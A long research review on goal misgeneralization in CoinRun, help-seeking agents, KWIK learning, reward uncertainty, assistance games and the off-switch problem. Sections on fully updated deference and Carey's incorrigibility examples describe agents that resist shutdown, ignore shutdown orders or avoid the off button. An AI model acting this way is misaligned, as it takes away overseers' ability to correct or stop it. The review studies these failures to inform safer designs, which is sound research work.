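The weak agent failed to capture the coin's position because PPO trained it on levels where that position never varied. From this one agent, the researchers conclude that PPO in general fails to capture parts of the world with no immediate bearing on reward. But PPO also trained their expert, which learned to collect coins wherever they were, so the failure is not a fixed property of the algorithm. Their advice that designers should improve what the agent represents or give the trigger another source of information is still sensible.

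### The 2026 follow-up

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) returned to CoinRun in *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert*. The results here come from a summary that Plaut, a co-author, included in his research agenda while the paper was still under submission and available only on request. The summary gives few details of the methods.

The ranking of methods differs considerably from the one in 2024, largely because the researchers changed the rules of the experiment. When the agent asks for help, the expert (renamed the mentor) now takes over for the rest of the level. Plaut explains that the team cares most about high-stakes uses, where an overseer should step in and stay whenever there is substantial uncertainty. The random baseline also changed, and now decides once, at the start of each level, whether to hand over the whole level.

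| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a request | Expert acts for one step | Expert plays the rest of the level |
| Rule called "random" | Fixed chance of asking at every step | Fixed chance of asking at the start of the level |
| Fixed chance at every step | About as good as the anomaly detectors | One of the two best methods, renamed "Heuristic" |
| Top action probability below a threshold | Worse than random | One of the two best methods |
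| Deep SVDD | About equal to random | Does not beat random |
| Ensemble | Not tested | Does not beat random |

The new baseline hands over a share p of levels, chosen at random, to the expert. If the weak agent averages N points alone and the expert averages E, the baseline averages (1 − p)N + pE. On a graph of points against help, this is a straight line from the weak agent to the expert. A method lies above the line only if it hands over at better moments than chance would, or hands over the levels where help is most needed.

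The renamed "Heuristic" does this without looking at the game, because the chance that it has asked for help grows as a level goes on. If the chance of asking is 0.5 percent per step and the weak agent finishes a level in 100 steps, the probability that it has asked by then is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If it runs past the coin and is stuck at the wall until the game stops it at 1,000 steps, the probability is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The weak agent therefore keeps most of the levels it solves quickly, and the expert takes over nearly all of those it fails by getting stuck. Plaut describes the rule as reasonable for anybody who has worked on a task for a while without solving it.

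The permanent handover probably also explains why the confidence trigger did better. In the 2024 study, an agent that asked for help at the right-hand wall got one expert move. In the follow-up, the same late request gives the expert control for the remaining time, so the expert can go back for the coin. The agent may be no better at noticing the coin than before.

The ensemble result is more surprising. An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, and the agent asks for help when they disagree. If some models had learned "coin" and others "right end", they would disagree where the two goals diverge. Yet the ensemble did not beat random handover. Plaut hypothesizes that researchers developed such methods for larger changes, and that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle for them. Every model may also have learned to run right, in which case they would not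 have disagreed about the goal. His summary omits the number of models and how the team measured disagreement, so the result is evidence against this ensemble in this game but can't yet support a general conclusion.

Methods also had little room to stand out. The returns on Plaut's graph range from about 8.2 to 9.6 points. If a coin still earned 10 points and everything else nothing, even the unaided weak agent got the coin on about four levels out of five, presumably because many relocated coins were in its path. An alarm could improve results only on the remaining fifth.

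### Nineteen environments and no consistent winner

Because a result from one game may depend on that game's peculiarities, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The paper later appeared in a journal as *YRC-Bench*, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". As in the 2024 study, a weak agent and an expert share one body, and a rule determines which of them acts at each step.

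Each time the agent asks for help, the benchmark subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 100 steps, its average is 0.1 points per step. With α at 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per request, or 2 points for 40 requests. With α at 1, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero. The researchers measured each rule at several values of α and combined the results into one score, the area under the curve.

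Even a simple threshold for asking for help is hard to choose, because designers don't have access to the expert or the altered environment when they build the rule. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation using only the training tasks. They train a deliberately poor agent on a small number of those tasks, have the real weak agent stand in for the expert, and pick the threshold that works best on the training tasks. This does require one fact about the altered environment, which is how badly the weak agent will do there. They also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitably poor agent, so the 19 environments include only those where the simulation was feasible.

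The study compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 rules. The methods included confidence triggers, Deep SVDD with various inputs, random asking, and an oracle trained with PPO directly on the altered environments, much like the skylines. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several. The confidence triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the order in the 2024 CoinRun study. A trigger's success in one game therefore gives a designer little reason to expect it to work in another.

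The oracle often performed far better. To find out why, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of each method at a time. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the altered environment made little difference in most environments, with CoinRun one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the simple rule with the oracle's neural network brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a single threshold on a single number is too crude and future methods should search among richer rules.

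This is good advice, but part of the gap may be impossible to close. The oracle learned its richer rule by practising on the altered environments with access to the expert. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't show whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so training a richer rule on them alone would not teach it to ask for help at the coin. The oracle's lead therefore reflects both a better kind of rule and information that a real agent wouldn't have.

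In 15 of the benchmark's 19 environments, the oracle did better when its input included the raw observations than when it had only the weak agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to do its task does not acquire helpful uncertainty information that a rule can easily extract. The result is consistent with the CoinRun skylines and covers a much wider range of tasks.

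However, these environments mostly test something other than goal ambiguity. The illustrated examples have larger mazes, harder CoinRun levels and blocks in new colours. The weak agent may lack the skill to finish the task, but the task is the same as before. An agent that lacks skill seems more likely to have low action confidence than one competently pursuing the wrong goal, so confidence triggers should, if anything, work better on this benchmark than when the coin is moved. Their mixed results on the benchmark are therefore discouraging for detecting goal ambiguity.

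### Small networks, simulated experts and a harmless mistake

The agents in the CoinRun studies learned only from one game and one reward. A system with broader training may well represent the coin, so the finding about missing features may not carry over. The finding about timing is more likely to carry over, because such a system could still show low confidence only at the wall.

The overseers were also much more convenient than real ones. In the 2024 experiment, the expert could supply a single action in the middle of a jump and then return control, dozens of times per level if necessary. No person could work like this, and Trinh and colleagues list longer periods of help as future work. The benchmark's expert agents never tire or make the kinds of mistakes people make, and the penalty for a request is the same whenever the agent asks.

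The CoinRun tests counted only performance on levels with relocated coins. An agent in real use would presumably spend most of its time in ordinary situations, where requests for help waste the overseer's time. An agent that asked at random would ask just as often in ordinary levels, and one with a confidence threshold at the 20th percentile would ask on a fifth of the steps there. The image skyline is the only rule in the CoinRun studies whose behaviour suggests that it would not ask for help in ordinary levels.

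The most serious limitation is that reaching the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that reaches the wall loses only time, so it can still complete the level if it asks for help late and the expert takes over. Plaut acknowledges that the "Heuristic" rule works only for this reason, and he suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it achieves the wrong goal. With a deadly wall 100 steps from the start, the rule in the example above would have asked in time on about 39 percent of levels, and a later request could not have helped on the rest. The confidence trigger would also lose most of its value if the agent's confidence still dropped only at the wall. Only a rule that prompted a request at the coin, as the image skyline did, would keep its advantage.

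## When can a learner provably know what its data leave open?

The triggers in the CoinRun experiments were added to a finished policy, with no guarantee that they would go off at the right moment. Other researchers have designed learners that keep track of what their data leave undecided. Under stated assumptions, they prove limits on how often such a learner will make mistakes or ask for help. These proofs apply to something like the CoinRun policy only if it meets those assumptions.

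### Tanks, brightness and dolls

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) called the task "ambiguity identification". He considers a system that learns what people value from outcomes they have labelled as good or bad. Suppose the good outcomes all show happy people, the bad ones show people suffering, and no example shows a doll labelled as worthless. The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system could then mass-produce animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. Soares concludes that a safe learner would have to notice dimensions along which its examples give no information and ask its operators about them.

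He illustrates the danger with an old story about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. It did well on photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to recognize brightness. The story is more parable than history, and its details vary. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell a version in which the classifier has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. They add a similar case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. It had made the slides for different types of bug on different days, and the classifier was going by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

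Taylor and colleagues call the problem "inductive ambiguity identification". They want a classifier that recognizes that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks the user about them. They argue that neural networks do not do this by default because they tend to be overconfident. A Bayesian classifier could do it if one of its variables tracked whether light levels matter, but choosing the right variables is difficult in practice.

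A learner can also ask many questions and miss the important one. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an online entry on the same problem, describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has settled on brightness and shows its user patches of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, who doesn't understand what is going on, answers "not a tank" each time. The classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count, so it has only located the edge of the wrong concept more precisely. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that had settled on the right end of the level might ask how close to the wall it has to get and never ask about the coin. The entry suggests, as one remedy, blocking the concept the system has learned, training it again, and seeing whether it learns something substantially different.

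### Learning that knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a formal version in 2008 called "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK. Taylor explained it as a game in a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also worked):

1. Before the game starts, there is a set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. The learner knows the set but not which member is true.
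2. In each round the learner receives a new input.
3. It can give an answer, but it loses the game if the answer differs from the true one by more than a set error ε.
4. Or it can say "don't know", in which case it sees a label for that input.

The learner has to avoid losing while saying "don't know" only a limited number of times. It keeps every hypothesis that has done well on the labels so far. If these hypotheses agree to within ε, it answers, and otherwise it says "don't know".

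If H is finite and the labels contain no errors, the learner asks for a label at most |H| − 1 times. It says "don't know" and asks only when at least two remaining hypotheses give different answers, so each label rules out at least one of them. The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so after |H| − 1 questions it would be the only one left.

Suppose H contains two goals, "coin" and "wall", and the learner has to say which way the character should move. On ordinary CoinRun levels both goals give the answer "right", so the learner answers without asking, however many it sees. Then it meets a level with the coin on a platform overhead. Under "coin" the answer is "jump" and under "wall" it is "right", so the learner says "don't know". The overseer answers "jump", which eliminates "wall". The learner has now used the one question the bound allows, and it will fetch coins from then on.

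If "coin" is not in H, only "wall" is left, so the bound is zero and the learner never asks for a label. It answers "right" under every platform with complete confidence, and nothing corrects it because it sees labels only when it asks.

Adding another wrong hypothesis may not help. Suppose H contains "wall" and "move right", two of the goals that fitted the CoinRun training levels. Both give the answer "right" when the coin is overhead, so the learner still doesn't ask. If the character can pass through the end wall and comes out on the far side, the goals disagree, because "wall" requires going back to the left and "move right" requires carrying on. The learner asks, and the overseer, who wants it to go back for the coin, correctly answers "left". This eliminates "move right" and leaves the learner certain that the goal is "wall", which is also wrong.

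### Realizability and the cost of a longer list

The assumption that H contains the truth is called *realizability*. Taylor doubts that it can hold for a system in the real world, because the universe is too large for a learner to represent in full. Efficient KWIK methods also exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. Szita and Szepesvári proposed a version in 2011 that tolerates some failures of realizability, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

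One response is to make H very large, but the learner may then ask a great many trivial questions. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation differences. It asks whether people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

The KWIK bound shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 incidental features, such as the background colour, never varied in training. For each one, H includes the goal "coin, unless this feature changes, in which case wall". With plain "coin" and plain "wall", that makes 1,002 hypotheses, so the learner could ask up to 1,001 questions. One would rule out plain "wall", and the other 1,000 would be about things like the background. If the designers deleted the conditional goals to save the overseer's time and one of those goals was true, the learner would be confidently wrong whenever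 that feature changed.

People manage to ignore most such possibilities, and a system with a good enough model of people might be able to work out which ones they care about. Soares thinks the hard part would be designing the system to use this knowledge correctly.

Taylor's own proposal was to replace realizability with a weaker condition called a *grain of truth*. The learner has a prior Q over possible answers, which is wrong in some unknown way, and P is the prior it ought to have had. The condition is that, for some number k and every hypothesis f,

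Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k.

So if the ideal prior gives "coin" a probability of 0.5 and k is 10, the learner must give it at least 0.05. The learner's prior can be far from the ideal one, but it can't give zero probability to anything that has nonzero probability under the ideal prior. The learner whose only hypothesis was "wall" fails the condition for every value of k.

Even a very small initial probability can be enough if evidence arrives. Suppose the learner gives "coin" a probability of 0.1 percent and "wall" the rest. If an overseer's answer is 99 times as likely under "coin", the probability of "coin" rises to about 9 percent, and a second such answer raises it to about 91 percent. But the learner has to ask to get these answers. A learner that ignored any hypothesis with a probability below 1 percent would never ask, so its probability for "coin" would stay at 0.1 percent.

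Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner could do well under this condition and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings, but the work was unfinished. The condition also leaves open how to choose a prior broad enough to satisfy it. (Learners that keep explicit probabilities over reward functions have the same problem when the true reward is missing from their list.)

### Asking a mentor when errors are permanent

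KWIK learning fits problems where any mistake is unacceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead allows every action to carry some risk of an irreversible error. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent's score is the probability that it gets through all the steps without a catastrophe. A good average is not enough, since an agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The paper therefore requires the agent's *total* shortfall compared with the mentor, called its regret, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The share of steps on which it asks must also approach zero.

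The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were. It learns only from the mentor, and it applies what it learns to similar situations through an assumption called *local generalization*. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

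Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as copying what the mentor would do now. The difference in safety depends on how far apart the two situations are.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. They get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn when no error is catastrophic. Realizability is still needed, but for the mentor's policy rather than for a list of goals. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

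The sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent can face situations it has never seen, and nobody resets the environment after a mistake. Trial and error can't work here in general, because if one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent can find out which is which only by risking the bad one.

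At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. Among the stored situations in which the mentor chose that action, the agent finds the one closest to its present situation. If it is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the new example. The ordinary algorithm also asks at random from time to time, which is how it keeps learning. In CoinRun, the agent would have many stored examples of the mentor running right toward a coin at the far end. If the distance took proper account of the coin's position, a situation with the coin overhead would be far from all of them, and the agent would ask.

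The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the worst-case bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps is about 3 percent for n = 1, 53 percent for n = 10 and 93 percent for n = 100. A real agent might ask much less often. But a video game image consists of thousands of numbers, and at that size the theorem barely limits how often the agent asks.

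### Declining to act

If no mentor is available, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent can follow this policy or abstain. If it abstains, it receives zero reward and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent measures unfamiliarity as distance from a central point where the policy is known to be beneficial, and the reward changes only gradually with distance.

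Liaw and Plaut first show that caution is necessary. Suppose the reward falls steadily with distance, and extreme situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then an agent that always follows its policy on the first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, has an infinite expected loss from that step alone. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there, and no algorithm can guarantee good results.

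The algorithm divides a trusted region around the central point into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the region. Inside it, the agent follows its policy in each cell until the rewards show that the policy does harm there, then abstains in that cell permanently. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, the number of steps, so it is about 14 for a million steps. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero as T grows.

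In the variant of CoinRun that Plaut suggested, reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, and the distance would be how far the coin is from the right end. The agent would follow its policy of running right on levels where the coin is nearly in its usual place, and would often pick it up on the way. On levels where the coin is somewhat farther from the right end, it would die several times and then stop trying. It would never try the levels with the most distant coins. This agent is much safer than the ordinary one, but it still doesn't know that "coin" was a possible goal. It has only learned on which levels running right works. It also needs someone to keep scoring its results after training, and it has to survive its early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because any loss becomes tolerable over a long enough period.

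### What an end-to-end policy lacks

The CoinRun policy learned directly from images and rewards, with no separate component for representing goals. The CoinRun expert shows that a neural network can represent the right policy, so realizability in the narrow sense is not the main problem. But ordinary training returns only one policy that fits the data, whereas a KWIK learner keeps every policy that does.

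The mentor and abstention theorems don't require a list of goals, but the agent must be able to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues argue that this is easier than it sounds, because the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not a full description of what makes situations similar. Still, the distance has to reflect differences that matter to the outcome. They give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as very different, even though they are nearly the same size.

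If the distance is computed from the features of a policy that ignores the coin, the agent will not notice a misplaced coin, and the theorem's guarantee fails. Let x be a view with the coin overhead and x′ the same view with the coin far to the right. The mentor jumps in x and runs right in x′. Suppose that in x jumping is perfectly safe and running right is fatal. Local generalization then requires 1 ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Because the features leave out the coin, the distance between the two views is zero, and no value of L satisfies the inequality.

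Measuring distance on the raw image avoids this, but the coin is so small that a threshold low enough to detect it would also make the agent ask about nearly every new background, which is the same problem that wind patterns posed.

A system might instead learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector can learn to do this from familiar inputs alone. They proved that it is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and found conditions under which it is possible. Their results concern inputs from categories absent in training, which is not quite the same as goal ambiguity. A new feature, such as a purple background, may have no bearing on the goal, and the goal can be ambiguous even when every object is familiar, as when a coin appears in a new place.

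Plaut considers it an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs amount to measuring similarity in a suitable way. The detectors his team tried in CoinRun give little evidence that they do.

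## Does it help to keep explicit probabilities over possible goals?

A KWIK learner rules out a candidate goal as soon as it conflicts with one piece of evidence. This is too strict for evidence from people, who make mistakes and whose actions may fit several goals to different degrees. A learner can instead keep a *reward posterior*, which gives each candidate reward function a probability. The learner updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, so a single mistake need not rule out a goal. A planner then looks for actions that do well given the probabilities.

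A policy trained end to end, like the one in CoinRun, has no explicit list of possible goals and their probabilities. Its goal is implicit in its weights, so nobody can look up how much probability it gives to reaching the wall. With an explicit posterior, designers can read that number, correct it, or have the agent ask a person whenever no goal reaches, say, 95 percent. But they have to supply the candidate goals, a starting probability for each, and a model of how evidence changes those probabilities.

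### Learning a goal from what people do

Suppose an agent watches a person take actions a₁ to a_T in situations s₁ to s_T. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal g:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g).

P(g) is the prior, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The other terms come from a model of the person. Researchers often use

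P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every available action a′. Q_g(s, a) measures how well action a serves goal g, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at very high β they almost always take the best action.

Watching a mentor run right on ordinary CoinRun levels leaves the odds between "coin" and "wall" at 50:50. Now suppose the coin is overhead and the mentor jumps. If the better move under each goal scores 1, the other scores 0 and β is 3, jumping is e³ (about 20) times as likely under "coin" as under "wall", so one jump raises the probability of "coin" to 95 percent. But the agent can calculate Q for "coin" only if it can find the coin in the image, and someone must have built or trained that ability.

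### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied Bayes' rule to the reward function itself. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind, so what they write is evidence about what they want and may be a poor guide elsewhere. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in training by their own true standards. If r̃ is the written reward and r a possible true one,

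P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r),

and P(r̃ | r) is high when an agent optimizing r̃ would earn a lot of r in training.

Suppose the designers of CoinRun could have rewarded either the coin or the wall, and they wrote "coin". In training, both rewards make the agent run to the right end, which is a perfect result under either goal. Each reward therefore has a probability of 0.5 whichever goal is the true one, and the posterior stays at 50:50. People who write "coin" usually mean it, but the method ignores that clue unless the prior includes it. Still, the method stops the agent from trusting the written reward in situations that the designers never pictured.

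The agent then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst-case reward. Early experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that this approach can reduce the side effects of a badly written reward. It helps most when one plan does fairly well under every likely goal. In CoinRun there may be no such plan, because touching the coin ends the level. If the coin is overhead halfway along, fetching it earns 10 points under "coin" and 0 under "wall", and running on earns the reverse. Either choice has a worst case of 0 and an average of 5. If the agent lost half a point by asking a person which goal is right, it would still earn 9.5.

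### Assistance games and the off switch

In an *assistance game*, the human takes part instead of just supplying evidence. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a human and an assistant who act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which encodes the goal and which only the human knows. Both players try to maximize

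J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)],

where hₜ and rₜ are the actions of the human and the assistant at step t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors called this *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from somebody's behaviour. In CIRL the assistant also has reason to ask questions, since its success depends on θ, and the human has reason to act informatively.

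*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot makes one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, which lets the human switch it off. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values.

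Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. In a more confident case, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01:

| Robot's choice | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act without asking | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who blocks every bad action | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Defer to a human who often makes mistakes | 0.34 | 0.72 |

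A perfect human lets the good action through and replaces the bad one with 0, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 in the uncertain case. In general, the gain over the better of the two alternatives is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)},

which is min{0.6, 0.8} = 0.6 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

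In the confident case, Δ is only 0.02. The game has no penalty for asking, but with a penalty of 0.05, deferring would be worth 0.94 and the robot would act alone. That would be the right choice if 0.99 were the correct probability. If the correct probability were 0.6, the robot would lose 0.2 on average by acting, and it could not detect the error from its own calculation.

In the last row of the table, which uses the earlier formula with β = 1, the human approves a good action 73 percent of the time and a bad one 12 percent of the time. Deferring is still the best choice in the uncertain case, but the confident robot does better by acting, even with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler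 an off switch. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might get the decision wrong.

Other papers relax the assumptions of the original off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if those estimates are uncertain. A model that outputs only a best guess does not meet this condition.

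### When the agent has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that this kind of deference is temporary. They call the problem *fully updated deference*.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to three goals that people might have, and no single outcome serves all three. Pursuing the right goal has a payoff of 10 and pursuing a wrong one has a payoff of 0, so a random guess averages 3.3. If people switch the agent off and pursue their goal themselves, the payoff is 6. If guessing and shutdown were the only options, the agent would accept shutdown. But it can also stay on, watch people until it knows which goal they have, and then pursue that goal. If the delay lowers the payoff by 1, this yields 9, so the agent prefers not to be switched off. A capable agent could work this out in advance and resist shutdown before it had learned anything.

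Keeping explicit probabilities over possible goals helps only if evidence can change them. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to listen to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if its reward were the average of the candidate rewards.

Defenders of assistance games reply that nothing in this example has gone wrong. If the people's goal is one of the three, they get 9 with the agent running and 6 without it, so they should want it to stay on. Resisting shutdown is harmful only if their true goal was never on the list, which is a fault in the prior that would cause trouble in many other designs too.

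This is a fair answer to the narrow argument, but it gives up much of what people hoped to gain from uncertainty. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between MIRI and CHAI, the Berkeley centre where much of the work on assistance games began. It imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI is uncertain about its goal and might ask good questions about colours, but it would never ask whether anybody wants the paperclips.

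Defenders also argue that full updating may be far off because people's values are hard to learn completely. An agent might stay usefully uncertain for a long time, perhaps long enough for researchers to find something better. That depends on how the uncertainty shrinks. In the confident case of the off-switch game, the robot stopped deferring because of a small penalty for doing so, even though it still had some doubt.

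*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent can tell from its observations what the human values, it can carry out its own shutdown, the human doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent knows what the human observes. The agent in this theorem is therefore no longer uncertain about the human's values, and it shuts down because it correctly concludes that shutdown is better.

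Another approach does not rely on uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. In a non-Archimedean utility, one consideration can take priority over another, no matter how much of the other is at stake. If obedience had this priority, a penalty of 0.05 for querying could not outweigh it. But a person has to notice the problem before giving such a command, so it does not help the agent notice ambiguity in its goal.

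### A sign error that no amount of evidence corrects

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small error can make an agent act badly even when its probabilities over goals are sound. In the paper's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is always worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, and the agent uses the recommendation to update its probabilities for θ. But in 10 percent of cases, a programmer has mistakenly written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the agent calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

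This faulty agent has the right prior over θ. It still chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends, because its formula values that action at 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1. The combination of a faulty formula and θ = 1 occurs 5 percent of the time and loses 50 points, which subtracts 2.5 points from the average. Nobody can earn more than 2 points in this game, so the average score is negative whatever the human does.

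Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the loss occurs. The faulty agent ignores the order because it expects at least 2 from carrying on. Programming the agent to obey shutdown orders unconditionally works. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent disobeys, which yields 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty agent can reach the risky outcome in a way that prevents anyone from ordering a shutdown, it does so. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct agent shut itself down. Offering exactly what the agent would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

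The theorems about deference assume that the agent's posterior is correct, and Carey's examples violate this assumption. He concludes that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not feasible. The faulty agent can be as unsure about θ as the designers wanted, but its formula prevents θ from affecting its choice. Similarly, the coin never affects the CoinRun policy's choice.

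### Noticing that no candidate goal fits

An agent may still detect that its list is incomplete. Carey discusses a check by Milli and colleagues, in which the agent obeys the human for a set number of steps and then tests whether its model predicts the human's recommendations. In a repeated version of Carey's game, this check should catch the sign error in the cases where it does damage. If θ is 1, the human keeps recommending the safe action, and the faulty model gives that recommendation a probability below 1 percent. Carey warns, though, that an agent protected against some kinds of error will still not respond to correction when it has another kind.

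Andreea Bobu and colleagues, who work on robots that learn from people's demonstrations and physical corrections, built a related check into the Bayesian update by estimating β along with the goal. The estimate is high when one of the candidate goals explains the person's actions, and low when the actions look close to random under every candidate. The robot can treat a low estimate as a sign that its list of goals is missing something. It then learns little from those actions instead of forcing them to fit the nearest goal.

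Suppose a person in a platform game can go left to a coin, right to a wall, or up to a gem. The person wants the gem, but the agent's list of possible goals contains only "coin" and "wall". Under "coin", going left scores 1, going up scores 0.5 because the platform is nearer the coin, and going right scores 0. Under "wall", going right scores 1 and the other moves score 0. The person goes up three times.

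If the agent fixes β at 5, going up has a probability of 7.5 percent under "coin" and 0.7 percent under "wall". Neither goal explains the behaviour well, but each move up is about 11 times more likely under "coin". After three moves the agent is 99.9 percent sure that the person wants the coin.

Now suppose the agent gives equal prior probability to β = 5 and β = 0. Random behaviour (β = 0) would produce an upward move a third of the time, far more often than either goal would at β = 5. After three moves, the probability of β = 0 is about 99 percent, while the probability of "coin" has barely moved from 50 percent. The agent has learned that no goal on its list explains this person's behaviour, so this would be a good time to ask.

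A low estimate of β could mean that the person is careless or that they are competently pursuing a goal that isn't on the list. A person who had trouble with the controls would also trigger the alarm, although asking would probably be sensible then too. More seriously, the check works only if the agent sees behaviour that the listed goals predict badly. An agent whose only hypothesis is "wall" would perfectly predict a mentor's behaviour on ordinary CoinRun levels, because the mentor always runs right. Its estimate of β would be high, so there would be no alarm. The alarm could come only after the agent had watched the mentor on a level with a misplaced coin, which it can't do if it is playing that level by itself.

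### CLIPS and the choice between hedging and guessing

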